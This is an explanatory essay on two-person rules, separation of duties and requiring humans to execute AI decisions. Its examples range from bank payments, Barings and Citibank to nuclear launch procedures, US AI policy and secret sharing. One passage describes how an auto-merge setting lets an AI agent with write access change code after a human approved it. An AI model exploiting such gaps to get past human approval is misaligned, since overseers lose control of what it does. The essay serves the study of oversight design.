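# Two-person rules, separation of duties and mandated human execution of AI decisions

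## What are two-person rules, separation of duties and mandated human execution?

A two-person rule allows an act to go ahead only if two authorised people take part, either of whom can stop it. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, where the members of a launch crew turn separate keys, and banks apply them to vaults and large payments. The rule is one of several safeguards based on the idea that nobody should be able to do something serious or hard to reverse alone. These safeguards differ in when people act, how much of the act each person sees, and how many refusals it takes to block the act.

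People who design and regulate artificial intelligence have recently borrowed the idea for systems that make decisions on someone's behalf. They propose requiring a human to approve the system's decisions or carry them out in person. Whether that human adds any safety depends on much the same things that make a second bank clerk useful or useless.

### One transfer, several pairs of hands

Suppose a bank has to send $40 million from a manufacturer's account to a supplier, and one clerk can make the payment alone. She reads the invoice, types in the amount and the account number, and presses send. The money would also go out if she typed $400 million by mistake, if she entered her cousin's account number instead of the supplier's, or if an outsider used her stolen password.

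Someone reconciling the books the next morning may notice a bad transfer. Auditors call this a detective check, because it finds a bad event after the fact, and they call a check that blocks the event beforehand preventive. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and writes the control standards they follow. The 2025 edition of its *Federal Internal Control Standards* gives preventive checks priority. A detective check is less useful the longer the repair takes, and $40 million sent to a foreign bank overnight may have been moved again by morning.

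In the arrangement banks call maker-checker, one person enters a transaction and another must confirm it. The checker catches an error such as an extra zero if she compares the screen with the invoice instead of just rereading the screen. An employee who wants to steal needs an accomplice, and an outsider needs a second password. Many bad payments still get through. A forged invoice that looks right to the maker will probably look right to the checker, and two clerks who agree to split the money can send it as easily as one could without the rule.

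The bank could also make its two clerks act at the same moment, as launch crews do. Working in sequence gives the checker time to ring the supplier, but she starts from somebody else's finished work, and her consent may be hours old when the money moves. Two people who act together both know that the payment is happening now, but they have little chance to look anything up. The *two-person control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is stricter than either arrangement. It requires at least two authorised people to keep the material under continuous surveillance, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". NIST uses the term more loosely in its catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which also treats two approvals of a computer command as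 two-person control.

One way a bank can use a third person is to have them check the same transaction, which defeats a conspiracy of two. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* draws on the court's findings to describe Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and an approver did the final review. Citibank still wired out about $900 million by mistake. To hold back the principal of a loan, as they intended, the staff had to tick three boxes in the software and enter an internal account number beside them, but all three people believed that one of the boxes was enough. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) says that a lawyer who researched a brief in the case found five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars.

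Or the bank can use the third person to split up the process, so that no one can complete it alone. This is called separation of duties. Maker-checker is its simplest form, and computer scientists have written formal models of separation of duties. One person decides that the manufacturer owes the money, another can move it, and a third keeps the books. GAO calls these functions authority, custody and accounting. A thief who can move money but can't change the ledger leaves a discrepancy that the bookkeeper will find. The drawback is that there may be nobody who sees the whole transaction. The person who releases the funds may never have seen the invoice, and all three people can miss a mistake that shows up only when their parts are compared.

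Large organisations may use k-of-n approval, in which a payment needs the consent of any k members of a named group of n, so that it doesn't have to wait when one particular officer is on holiday. Pushing a bad transfer through takes k dishonest members, and blocking one takes n − k + 1 members who refuse. Two-of-two and two-of-five schemes both require two signatures, but a single officer can block a transfer under two-of-two, while four must refuse under two-of-five because any two willing members can approve it.

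### Mistakes and wrongdoing

All these arrangements catch honest mistakes and stop people who mean to do wrong. The phrase "incorrect or unauthorized" in the NIST glossary covers both purposes. NIST's catalogue of safeguards gives a narrower reason for dual approval, which is to reduce the risk from insiders.

To catch a mistake, the second person must be competent enough to tell a correct payment from an incorrect one. Pointing out the mistake takes little courage, since a maker who has typed an extra zero will normally be grateful to hear about it.

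Stopping deliberate wrongdoing takes willingness to refuse. Suppose the manufacturer's finance director tells a payments clerk to send $40 million tonight to a firm he owns. The clerk can see what is going on without special training, but she must be ready to say no to a man who can dismiss her. GAO uses the term "management override" for cases where someone senior gets around the controls. It considers separation of duties a way to reduce the risk, but not to eliminate it, because employees can always collude.

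A checker can easily have one of the two qualities without the other. An expert who does as he's told protects well against typing errors but not at all against misconduct by the director. A stubborn clerk who didn't understand the loan software would have been no help to Citibank. Stopping clever fraud takes both qualities, because a skilled thief makes the bad payment look ordinary, and the checker must recognize it and then refuse it.

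Collusion and error also call for different remedies. NIST suggests that organisations rotate the people who give dual approval, so that no pair works together long enough to collude. Rotation may reduce competence, though, if each newcomer has to learn the work. A second human may not be the best safeguard against simple mistakes, since GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. A program that matches a figure against an invoice doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, but it offers less protection against a director who can order someone to change the program. All these safeguards also delay actions that should go ahead, and NIST tells organisations to weigh that risk wherever public safety depends on an immediate response.

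### Four conditions

Whether a second person does either job comes down to four conditions.

1. *She can stop the act.* If she withholds her part, the thing doesn't happen.
2. *She knows what the act is.* It isn't enough to know that a payment is waiting. She has to know who gets it and why, and what would make it wrong.
3. *She judges independently.* The enemy here is dependence, the degree to which one checker's failure makes the other's more likely. Citibank's three employees shared one false belief about the software, and on that point they were worth little more than one employee.
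4. *Nobody can simply swap her out.* Substitution means replacing someone who refuses with someone who will comply. If the finance director can send the clerk home and call in the next one, her refusal has cost him ten minutes.

The person who must approve or carry out an act mainly needs knowledge and independence to guard against mistakes. The power to stop the act and protection from being replaced matter more against wrongdoing, especially when the wrongdoer is that person's boss.

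Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a comparable list for people who supervise AI systems in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They say an effective supervisor has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation she is deciding in), self-control, and fitting intentions for the role. Causal power and epistemic access match the first two conditions above. "Pseudo-options" don't count as causal power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or input that everyone in the workplace ignores by default. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the person's state of mind. Someone whose job is so dull that she can't keep her attention on it lacks self-control in their sense, and willingness to refuse would fall under fitting intentions.

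None of their four conditions deals with the other people in the arrangement, but dependence and substitution do. Substitution can still be expressed in their terms, as a limit on how long a person's stop button works. If a clerk refuses to carry out a decision and her boss can replace her in ten minutes, her refusal stops the decision for only ten minutes.

The conditions also seem to affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence of how people felt, which may differ from what they actually knew. But it suggests that an organisation that takes away someone's power to stop an act may also weaken their sense of responsibility.

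### A human beside an AI delegate

Suppose the manufacturer lets an AI delegate handle its payments. An AI delegate is an AI system with authority to decide or act on behalf of a principal, the person or body whose decision or order others carry out. Here the principal is the manufacturer. A human can have three roles alongside such a system.

A person can have one of three roles when an AI system handles a $40 million payment to a supplier. She can receive advice, in which case the system recommends the payment and she decides for herself whether to send the money. She can be an approver, whose consent is necessary before someone or something else acts. In this role, she clicks a button to approve a payment that the system has decided on and prepared, and the system then sends the money. Or she can be an executor, who must personally perform the act for it to take effect. The system may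 still decide everything about the payment, but it has no login at the bank, so she must log in and make the transfer herself. Mandated human execution is a requirement of this last kind, that a human and not the AI delegate perform the consequential step.

Engineers have graded the division of labour between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by the role left to the user, which shrinks from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer as the agent gains autonomy. Their "approver" has a weaker role than the one defined above. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this user has to step in only when the agent hits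 an obstacle it can't resolve by itself, so much depends on the agent's ability to tell when it is stuck. The "user" in this scheme may also be another AI system, so drafters who want a human approver need to specify one.

The executor has no obvious place on this ladder, since the machine may do all of the deciding and none of the final acting. Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency fits this case better. Autonomy is how far a system is designed to run without the user's involvement, and agency is its capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on its tools. A system with only a calculator has little agency, however long it runs unattended. An approval step limits autonomy, because the system has to ask before using a tool it has, whereas mandated human execution limits agency by withholding the tool.

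An approval step is software, and somebody can configure it badly. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) gives an example from programming, where a developer can set a proposed change to merge automatically into the shared code once reviewers have approved it and the tests have passed. The merge may happen after the human who approved it has moved on. If someone without write access adds new changes, the automatic merge switches off, but it stays on if the changes come from anyone with write access, including an AI agent. The merged code can therefore differ from the code a person approved, unless the developers turn on optional settings that prevent this. When a human must execute the act herself, she is present when it happens, and her consent to an earlier version isn't enough to complete it.

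Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section's official title, recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* entry, describes it as a "Sense of Congress". The section concerns decisions made by a president rather than a machine, but the principle is the same: a human must carry out the last step, even if other steps are automated.

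*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a book on the design of company software, recommends separating the roles of proposing, deciding and executing, but lets software do much of the executing. People write the rules, audit the results and rule on acts that can't be undone. It argues that AI under these controls can act faster and more widely than AI that may only advise.

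Requiring a person to carry out a decision doesn't guarantee that they will exercise judgement, either. Rubber-stamping means giving required consent without really examining what one is consenting to, and an executor can do the equivalent by copying an account number from the AI delegate's screen into the bank's without checking it. Someone who checks the details but misses an error isn't rubber-stamping. The bank's records won't show whether the executor read the invoice, because the signature is the same either way.

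## How does the nuclear two-person rule work, and whom does it not bind?

Pairs of US Air Force officers control the country's Minuteman III nuclear missiles, and under the two-person rule neither officer can launch one alone. The rule protects against an officer who loses his mind and against a crew acting on an unauthorised order. It doesn't bind the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent.

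### From the order to the launch

A launch order arrives as a coded message. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, missile crews need a launch code that comes from outside the launch centre, so they can't make up an order even if both officers want to launch.

The officers first check whether the order is genuine. A safe in the launch centre holds authenticators, each a sealed envelope containing a verification code. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They take out an authenticator and compare its code with the one in the message. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before they send either the command that readies the missiles or the one that launches them.

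Each officer then puts a key into a separate switch, and they turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II, an older missile with the same arrangement.

A second crew, in another launch centre, must also verify the order and turn its keys. If only one crew sends the launch command, a timer starts. The Air Force sets it to at least 30 minutes to give crews elsewhere time to notice the command and block it. The timer suggests that a single crew's command would eventually launch a missile if nobody blocked it, so the second crew's agreement may be necessary only for a quick launch.

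The Air Force therefore tries to ensure that someone can always stop a launch. At least two launch centres in a squadron must normally monitor every silo and be able to inhibit a launch from it. If one centre could send a launch command that no other centre could see and block, personnel must lock the missile's safety switch by hand. The control panel of a centre operating alone normally holds only the inhibit code, so its crew can stop a launch but not start one. At high alert levels, the Air Force may also give such a centre the launch codes, but it then puts two full crews in the room, and both must authenticate the order.

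One of the two officers on a crew may sleep on duty as long as nothing dangerous is within reach. Both must be awake when the authenticator container is unlocked, when an outsider is in the room (apart from certain senior commanders), or when the blast door isn't secure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two crews that broke this rule in 2013, one at Minot in North Dakota and one at Malmstrom in Montana, by leaving the blast door open while an officer slept. The Air Force punished the commander and deputy of each crew.

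### Maintenance and custody

No crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war, so in practice the rule almost always applies to repair, storage and transport. The U.S. Air Force calls its version the Two-Person Concept. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times, "each capable of promptly detecting an incorrect act or improper procedure". A guard who only watches doesn't count unless he understands the repair well enough to recognise sabotage, and even someone who does may still miss a mistake.

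Both members of the team must know the safety requirements of the task and pass a screening programme that covers their health, personnel record and professional qualifications. Two people who have only interim certification can't form a team. If either member sees the other doing something wrong, she must stop it immediately. Failing to do so is an offence under military law.

A violation occurs when one person alone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no damage was done. The Air Force defines opportunity as having the necessary time and physical proximity. When more than two people are present, for example, the instruction allows one of them to use a lavatory inside the restricted area without an observer, provided that he can't get to the weapon from there and the others know where he is.

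The U.S. Air Force also now claims less for the rule. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act, while the 2020 instruction aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The 2020 wording seems more accurate, since two people can look at the same component and miss the same fault.

Storage follows a similar rule. One approved method is to lock sensitive components in a vault with two padlocks that no individual can open alone, and to fit motion detectors that report to a staffed post elsewhere. In the launch centres, a two-person team inspects the numbered seals on the control equipment at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew hasn't changed. If a seal is broken, the team has to guard the equipment until someone restores the seal, although a broken seal doesn't prove tampering.

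These measures would not stop two people who had agreed to cheat, so for the most sensitive material the Air Force adds separation of duties to the two-person rule. It doesn't allow any courier or installation team to hold a combination of codes that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon. It calls this division of information split knowledge, and its definition covers two-person teams as well as individuals. Before a simulated launch test, two people who were not on the team that prepared the silo must inspect it.

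The Department of Energy, which designs the warheads, bars anyone with access to Sigma 14, its category of secrets about ways to defeat a weapon's safeguards, from two-person teams that could get near a weapon. The knowledge that might make these people the best at spotting sabotage would also make them the best at committing it.

### What the crew can and cannot judge

A maintenance team can check a colleague's actions against a written procedure. A launch crew has much less information to check. It can verify that a message carries the right code, but the code does not show whether the attack is wise or lawful.

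Under the definitions behind the two-person rule, an authentic presidential order is authorised whatever its merits. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines deliberate unauthorised use to include "a nuclear detonation not authorized by the President". Similarly, for the purpose of safety design, the Air Force treats targeting data as valid when it arrives through national command channels.

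The president and his advisers can discuss the decision only before he gives the order. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, describes what happens if sensors detect an attack. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who explain the options. A military aide who stays near the president carries a case of communications equipment, reportedly with a book of prepared war plans. The president identifies himself with codes from a card known as the "biscuit" and transmits the order. The Pentagon and Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, then carry it out.

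Nobody in this sequence has a formal veto. General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. His role was to help authenticate the order and ensure that the president was "fully informed". General John Hyten said at his confirmation hearing that the commander of Strategic Command advises the president, who makes the decision.

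The law does offer one ground for refusal. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that military personnel must obey orders that are legal and come from competent authority. Under the laws of armed conflict, a nuclear attack would have to be necessary and proportionate and distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. A general who raises such doubts must also persuade the president, because he can't withhold a key.

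The two-person rule binds almost everyone, including technicians, who may not be alone with a warhead, but it does not bind the president, who can decide alone to use one.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to become a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took the view that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. It removed him from the course and later discharged him.

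The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who later brought the case to wider attention, pointed out that the procedure checks only who gave the order and whether the message is authentic. No step tests whether the person who gave the order is sane, which is what Hering had asked about.

The Air Force still had a serious reason not to want launch officers to decide the matter themselves. People who work with nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and never detonate otherwise. Launch officers underground know very little about the president's state of mind. If each had to be sure the president was of sound mind before turning a key, some would probably refuse a lawful order to retaliate, and an enemy might count on that.

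This is a good argument against making launch officers judge the president's sanity, but it doesn't show that nobody should. Someone who took part in the emergency conference would be much better placed to do it.

### Should a second official have to agree?

One proposal is to require the consent of another official, such as the defence secretary, or of Congress. It isn't clear that Congress could impose this by law. The Congressional Research Service treats the president's authority as inherent in his constitutional role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that this authority also reflects statutes, including one that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver nuclear material to the Defense Department. Congress can rewrite statutes, so its power to require a second person's consent may depend on how much of the president's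 authority comes from them rather than from the Constitution.

The main practical objection to requiring a second official's consent is that it could take too long. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that. Detecting the attack and transmitting orders would use some of that time, and some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness". If the second official were dead, unreachable or undecided, the president couldn't retaliate in time. An enemy might also have a reason to kill that official first.

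Congress could reduce this last risk by letting any one of several named officials give consent, a form of k-of-n approval. The president could then go ahead if one of them was missing. But he could also look for one who agreed with him, and if he could dismiss those who refused, the requirement would protect against very little.

Supporters of a second consent answer that the ten-minute scenario is only one of several. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. A president could order a first strike when no missile is on its way, and no legal barrier apart from the laws of armed conflict prevents it. In that case, the delay from consultation would do little harm. The Congressional Research Service reports that even people who want Congress to have a say agree there would be no time for it under nuclear attack.

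Other critics think the time pressure itself is the danger. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and a president who had retaliated within half an hour of one would have started a nuclear war. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, some experts think the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from combining one person's command with the option to launch on warning. Defenders of the present system reply that US forces can survive a first attack, so the president can wait. They also think that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

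This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the objection about time. If the president usually has time to wait for better information, he usually has time to ask someone else. The case against requiring a second person's consent is weak for first use and strongest for retaliation while missiles are in the air and the chain of command is under attack.

The bills that the Congressional Research Service lists from the current Congress reflect this division. They include the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 and the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025. Another bill would only require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress hasn't declared war. Notification alone would not let Congress stop the order.

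### The submarine B-59

The best-known case of an officer whose refusal to consent may have prevented nuclear use comes from the Soviet navy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships were dropping small explosive charges to force the submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew was exhausted by the heat and had lost contact with Moscow.

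Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on B-59, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. By Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The boat surfaced instead. In the popular version, all three officers had to consent and Arkhipov alone refused. Arkhipov happened to be travelling on the boat, so in that version a third officer's consent was needed only because he was aboard.

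Orlov's account became widely known only about forty years after the event, and other Soviet submariners have disputed that Savitsky gave such an order. Accounts also differ on whose permission the torpedo required. Even if Orlov remembered correctly, he described a conversation that calmed an angry captain, not a formal vote that one man blocked.

If the episode happened roughly as Orlov told it, it is evidence for the value of a second opinion more than for the value of a second key. Arkhipov was a senior officer who knew the situation and could argue about whether to attack at all. The two officers in a Minuteman launch centre judge only whether an order is valid. The captain and executive officer of a US missile submarine must also agree that an order is valid, and the crew needs an authorisation code from outside the boat. Needing the code makes it harder for a frightened captain to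 start a nuclear war, but it also means that someone else has already made the decision by the time the officers confer.

### Rules on AI in nuclear command

The US rules on AI follow the same division between deciding and carrying out. In 2024 the House of Representatives proposed declaring a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear decisions, while the Senate had no equivalent, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Congress instead enacted section 1638, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the working of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

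Sources describe its legal force differently. *Nuclear command and control*, an online encyclopedia entry, calls it a mandate with the force of federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls it a policy statement, which fits the section's "Sense of Congress" title. Congress did enact the section, but "should not" is weaker than "may not", and the quoted policy names no system that the military must keep out.

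It is also narrower in scope than the government's earlier commitment. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a president with ten minutes to decide depends on information from the warning system. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop section 1638, describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. General Anthony Cotton, when he led Strategic Command, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

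Early warning already has an equivalent of a second checker, which the military calls dual phenomenology. It means confirming an attack with two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. A fault that causes a false reading in one is less likely to cause one in the other. If the military used one AI program to interpret both, an error in that program could undo much of this independence, even if a human still made the decision and other humans turned the keys.

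The weapon's hardware enforces part of the requirement for human action. Modern safety requirements call for two independent electrical locks, known as stronglinks, in a warhead's firing system. One responds only to a signal that represents human intent. The weapon can't store that signal, so a person must enter it. The lock therefore guards against accidental detonation and against a weapon that arms itself, but it can't distinguish between a person's reasons for entering the signal.

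China also accepted the general principle in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and gave neither country the right to inspect the other's command systems. It also didn't define human control, so a leader who approves a machine's recommendation within minutes could arguably claim to satisfy it.

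Congress has since legislated more broadly on military AI. LawAI, a legal research group, counts nearly two dozen provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The most notable include a steering committee on advanced AI and a common framework for assessing the models that the Defense Department uses. Neither is specific to nuclear weapons. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch among the matters covered by the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026), from July, analyses the bill as the Senate Armed Services Committee passed it. That text can still change before it becomes law, as the House's phrase about a human in the loop did in 2024.

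## How do banks, companies and computer systems divide one act among several people?

The two officers in a launch centre do the same job at the same moment. Companies more often use separation of duties, which gives different people different parts of a transaction. GAO's three functions are authorising a transaction, holding the asset and recording the transaction. Accountants usually add a fourth, reconciling, which means comparing the records with something outside them, such as a bank statement or a stock count. Computer scientists have turned this division into rules that software can enforce, and AI companies apply a version of it to their most valuable files.

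### Four jobs and one theft

Suppose an employee of the manufacturer wants to steal $10,000. If she does only one of the four jobs, she has to get the money past somebody else, but doing any two of them gives her a way to steal it.

| Jobs she holds | How she takes the money |
|---|---|
| Authorising and holding | She approves an invoice from a supplier she has invented and pays it herself. The bookkeeper receives complete paperwork. |
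| Authorising and recording | She approves the invented invoice and books it as a repair, so nobody expects a delivery. The cashier pays it in good faith. |
| Authorising and reconciling | She approves the invented invoice. Later, she is also the person who should ask why the goods never arrived. |
| Holding and recording | She sends the money to herself without any invoice and enters it in the books as a bank charge. |
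| Holding and reconciling | She sends the money to herself and certifies that the bank statement agrees with the books. |
| Recording and reconciling | She replaces a real supplier's account number with her own. The cashier sends an approved payment there, and she reports that everything matches. |

Thefts that divert a real supplier's money would come out sooner than those that pay an invented one, because a real supplier complains when its money doesn't arrive.

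An employee who holds two of the jobs and uses them to commit fraud also has to keep colleagues away from them, which is one reason banks make staff in sensitive posts take holidays. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisation they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, but the median was at least 18 months where the culprit refused to take holidays or was unwilling to share duties.

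A firm with three office staff can't give each of the four jobs to a different person. The owner can address the most serious risk by doing the reconciling herself, as long as the bank sends statements directly to her and she actually reads them before anyone else does.

### Vaults and signatures

Banks use a simple two-person rule for things they can lock up. Two officers each know half of a vault's combination, or each hold the key to one of its two locks. A safe-deposit box works the same way, with one key for the customer and one for the bank. The arrangement usually fails because people bypass it for convenience. For example, an officer going on leave gives her half of the combination to the colleague who knows the other half, and that colleague can then open the vault alone.

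A company gives its bank a mandate that names the people who can sign for its payments. A mandate might accept any two of five directors (k-of-n approval). A stricter one has two lists, perhaps finance staff and directors, and requires a signature from each, so that two finance staff can't empty the account together. Many mandates require the second signature only above a certain amount, so a dishonest clerk can get around a $10,000 limit by sending two payments of $9,000.

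The bank checks only that the signatures are the right ones, so it would not detect it if the second director had signed a book of blank cheques before going on holiday.

### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after huge losses at its futures business in Singapore. Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader there, ran both the front office, which makes the trades, and the back office, which confirms, settles and records them.

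Leeson put losing trades into account 88888, an error account, which traders normally use for small mistakes awaiting correction. The settlement staff worked for him, and he kept the account out of the reports that the London office relied on. But he couldn't hide his need for cash, because a futures exchange demands more deposits, called margin, as a position loses money. The London office sent him hundreds of millions of pounds without checking his requests against the trades he had reported.

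Administrators took over the Barings group on 26 February, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the loss at £827 million the next day and £927 million once all the positions were closed. A quarter of the loss occurred on a single day, so even a good monthly reconciliation could have come too late to prevent much of it.

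The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). According to Finance Train's student summary, *Barings Bank*, the inquiry concluded that Leeson had traded without authority and concealed it, that a "serious failure of controls and managerial confusion" had kept Barings from noticing, and that the external auditors, supervisors and regulators hadn't detected it either. When the House of Lords (1995) debated the report, Lord Eatwell described the failure of management as total.

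In 1994 Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could start transactions and then have them settled and recorded on his own instructions. They recommended taking some of the back-office work away from him, but nobody did.

A separate head of settlements would probably have found account 88888 long before 1995, but only if she had reported to London. If she had reported to Leeson, he could still have told her what to record, even though they held separate jobs. London's failure to question the margin payments was a different problem, because the people who sent the money didn't work for Leeson and had enough information to become suspicious.

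### Rules that software can enforce

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the two-key idea into computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of separation of privilege holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people, organisations or programs can keep the keys. A single accident, deception or breach of trust then can't open the lock. Their examples were the safe-deposit box and the firing of nuclear weapons. Because a program can hold a key, their principle doesn't always require two humans.

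David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) is closer to the accountants' version. Military computer security at the time mostly aimed to stop people from reading secrets. Clark and Wilson observed that companies care more about whether their data are correct, and proposed two mechanisms to keep them correct.

One is the well-formed transaction. Users cannot edit a bank balance directly. They have to run an approved program that changes the data in a permitted way, for example by debiting one account whenever it credits another, and that writes to a log nobody can erase.

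To separate duties, the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. For example, the list might allow Ana to run the invoice-entry program on the supplier accounts and Ben to run the payment program on the same accounts. Somebody has to certify that the list assigns incompatible steps to different people, and a person who certifies a program may not run it. Otherwise, Ana could certify a payment program with a hidden flaw and then exploit it.

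Clark and Wilson illustrate separation of duties with a purchase in four steps: approving the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice, and authorising payment. If one person can do all four, she can pay a company that doesn't exist. The books will still balance. The only sign of the fraud will be that the warehouse doesn't contain what the records show, so somebody has to count the stock, however good the software is.

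A system can separate duties in a fixed way or transaction by transaction. Under fixed separation, Ana can enter payments but never check them. Under per-transaction separation, which computer scientists call dynamic, she can do both, but she can't check a payment she entered herself, so the software has to record who did what to each payment.

Suppose a team of four has two permanent makers, including Ana, and two permanent checkers, one of whom is her accomplice. If the software picks a checker at random, a dishonest payment from Ana has a one-in-two chance of reaching the accomplice. Under per-transaction separation, any of her three colleagues might check it, so the chance falls to one in three. Clark and Wilson recommended choosing people at random for this reason. But if Ana can choose her own checker, per-transaction separation makes collusion easier, because she and a friend can take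 turns approving each other's thefts.

NIST's catalogue of safeguards lists actions that may need dual authorisation (approval by two people), including changing important parts of a system, deleting backups, and moving or deleting audit records. An intruder or dishonest administrator would want to delete backups to make damage permanent, and to move or delete audit records to hide it. For system changes and backup deletions, NIST says both people should have the skill to tell whether the action is right. But its standard sets of controls leave out dual authorisation, even for high-impact systems, so organisations have to decide for themselves whether to add it.

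### Splitting a key into shares

An administrator who controls the software can usually switch off its approval rule. Cryptography can make the rule harder to get around by ensuring that no single person has the key.

Adi Shamir opened *How to Share a Secret* (1979) with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each scientist one number instead.

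A small example needs any two of three people. Let the secret be 7, and use only the whole numbers from 0 to 10, going back to 0 after 10 as a clock goes back to 1 after 12. The person setting up the scheme picks another number at random, say 3, and calculates

share = 7 + 3 × (the holder's number).

Holder 1 gets 10, holder 2 gets 2 (13 wrapped round) and holder 3 gets 5 (16 wrapped round). The person who set it up then destroys the 7 and the 3.

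If holders 2 and 3 meet, they can see that the share goes up by 3 from one holder to the next. The secret is the value at position 0, two steps back from holder 2, so they calculate 2 − 6 = −4, which wraps round to 7. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their shares go from 10 to 5. That change of −5 wraps round to 6, or 3 per step, so one step back from 10 gives 7 again.

On her own, Holder 1 knows only that the secret and the random number add up to 10 on this clock. The secret could be 0 with a random number of 10, or 1 with 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Each is as likely as it was before she saw her share, so she has learned nothing about the secret. If the numbers didn't wrap round, the sizes of the shares could reveal something about it.

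The shares lie on a straight line, and two points determine a line. To require three people, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime number so that nobody can guess the secret.

Shamir suggested the method for signing company cheques. Any three executives could sign by combining their shares. The company can divide the power to sign however it chooses, and can even exempt someone from the rule. In Shamir's example, a president who is given three shares can sign alone.

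When the holders of a split key combine their shares, the whole key exists for a moment on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it. Newer threshold-signature methods avoid this by having each holder produce part of a signature, so the full key never exists in one place. No method of this kind can verify that the holders understand what they are signing, a weakness that affected the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

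### What the fraud figures can't settle

The argument so far depends on the assumption that needing an accomplice makes fraud harder. ACFE's study may offer evidence on this. Fraud examiners supplied details of cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, including how many people took part.

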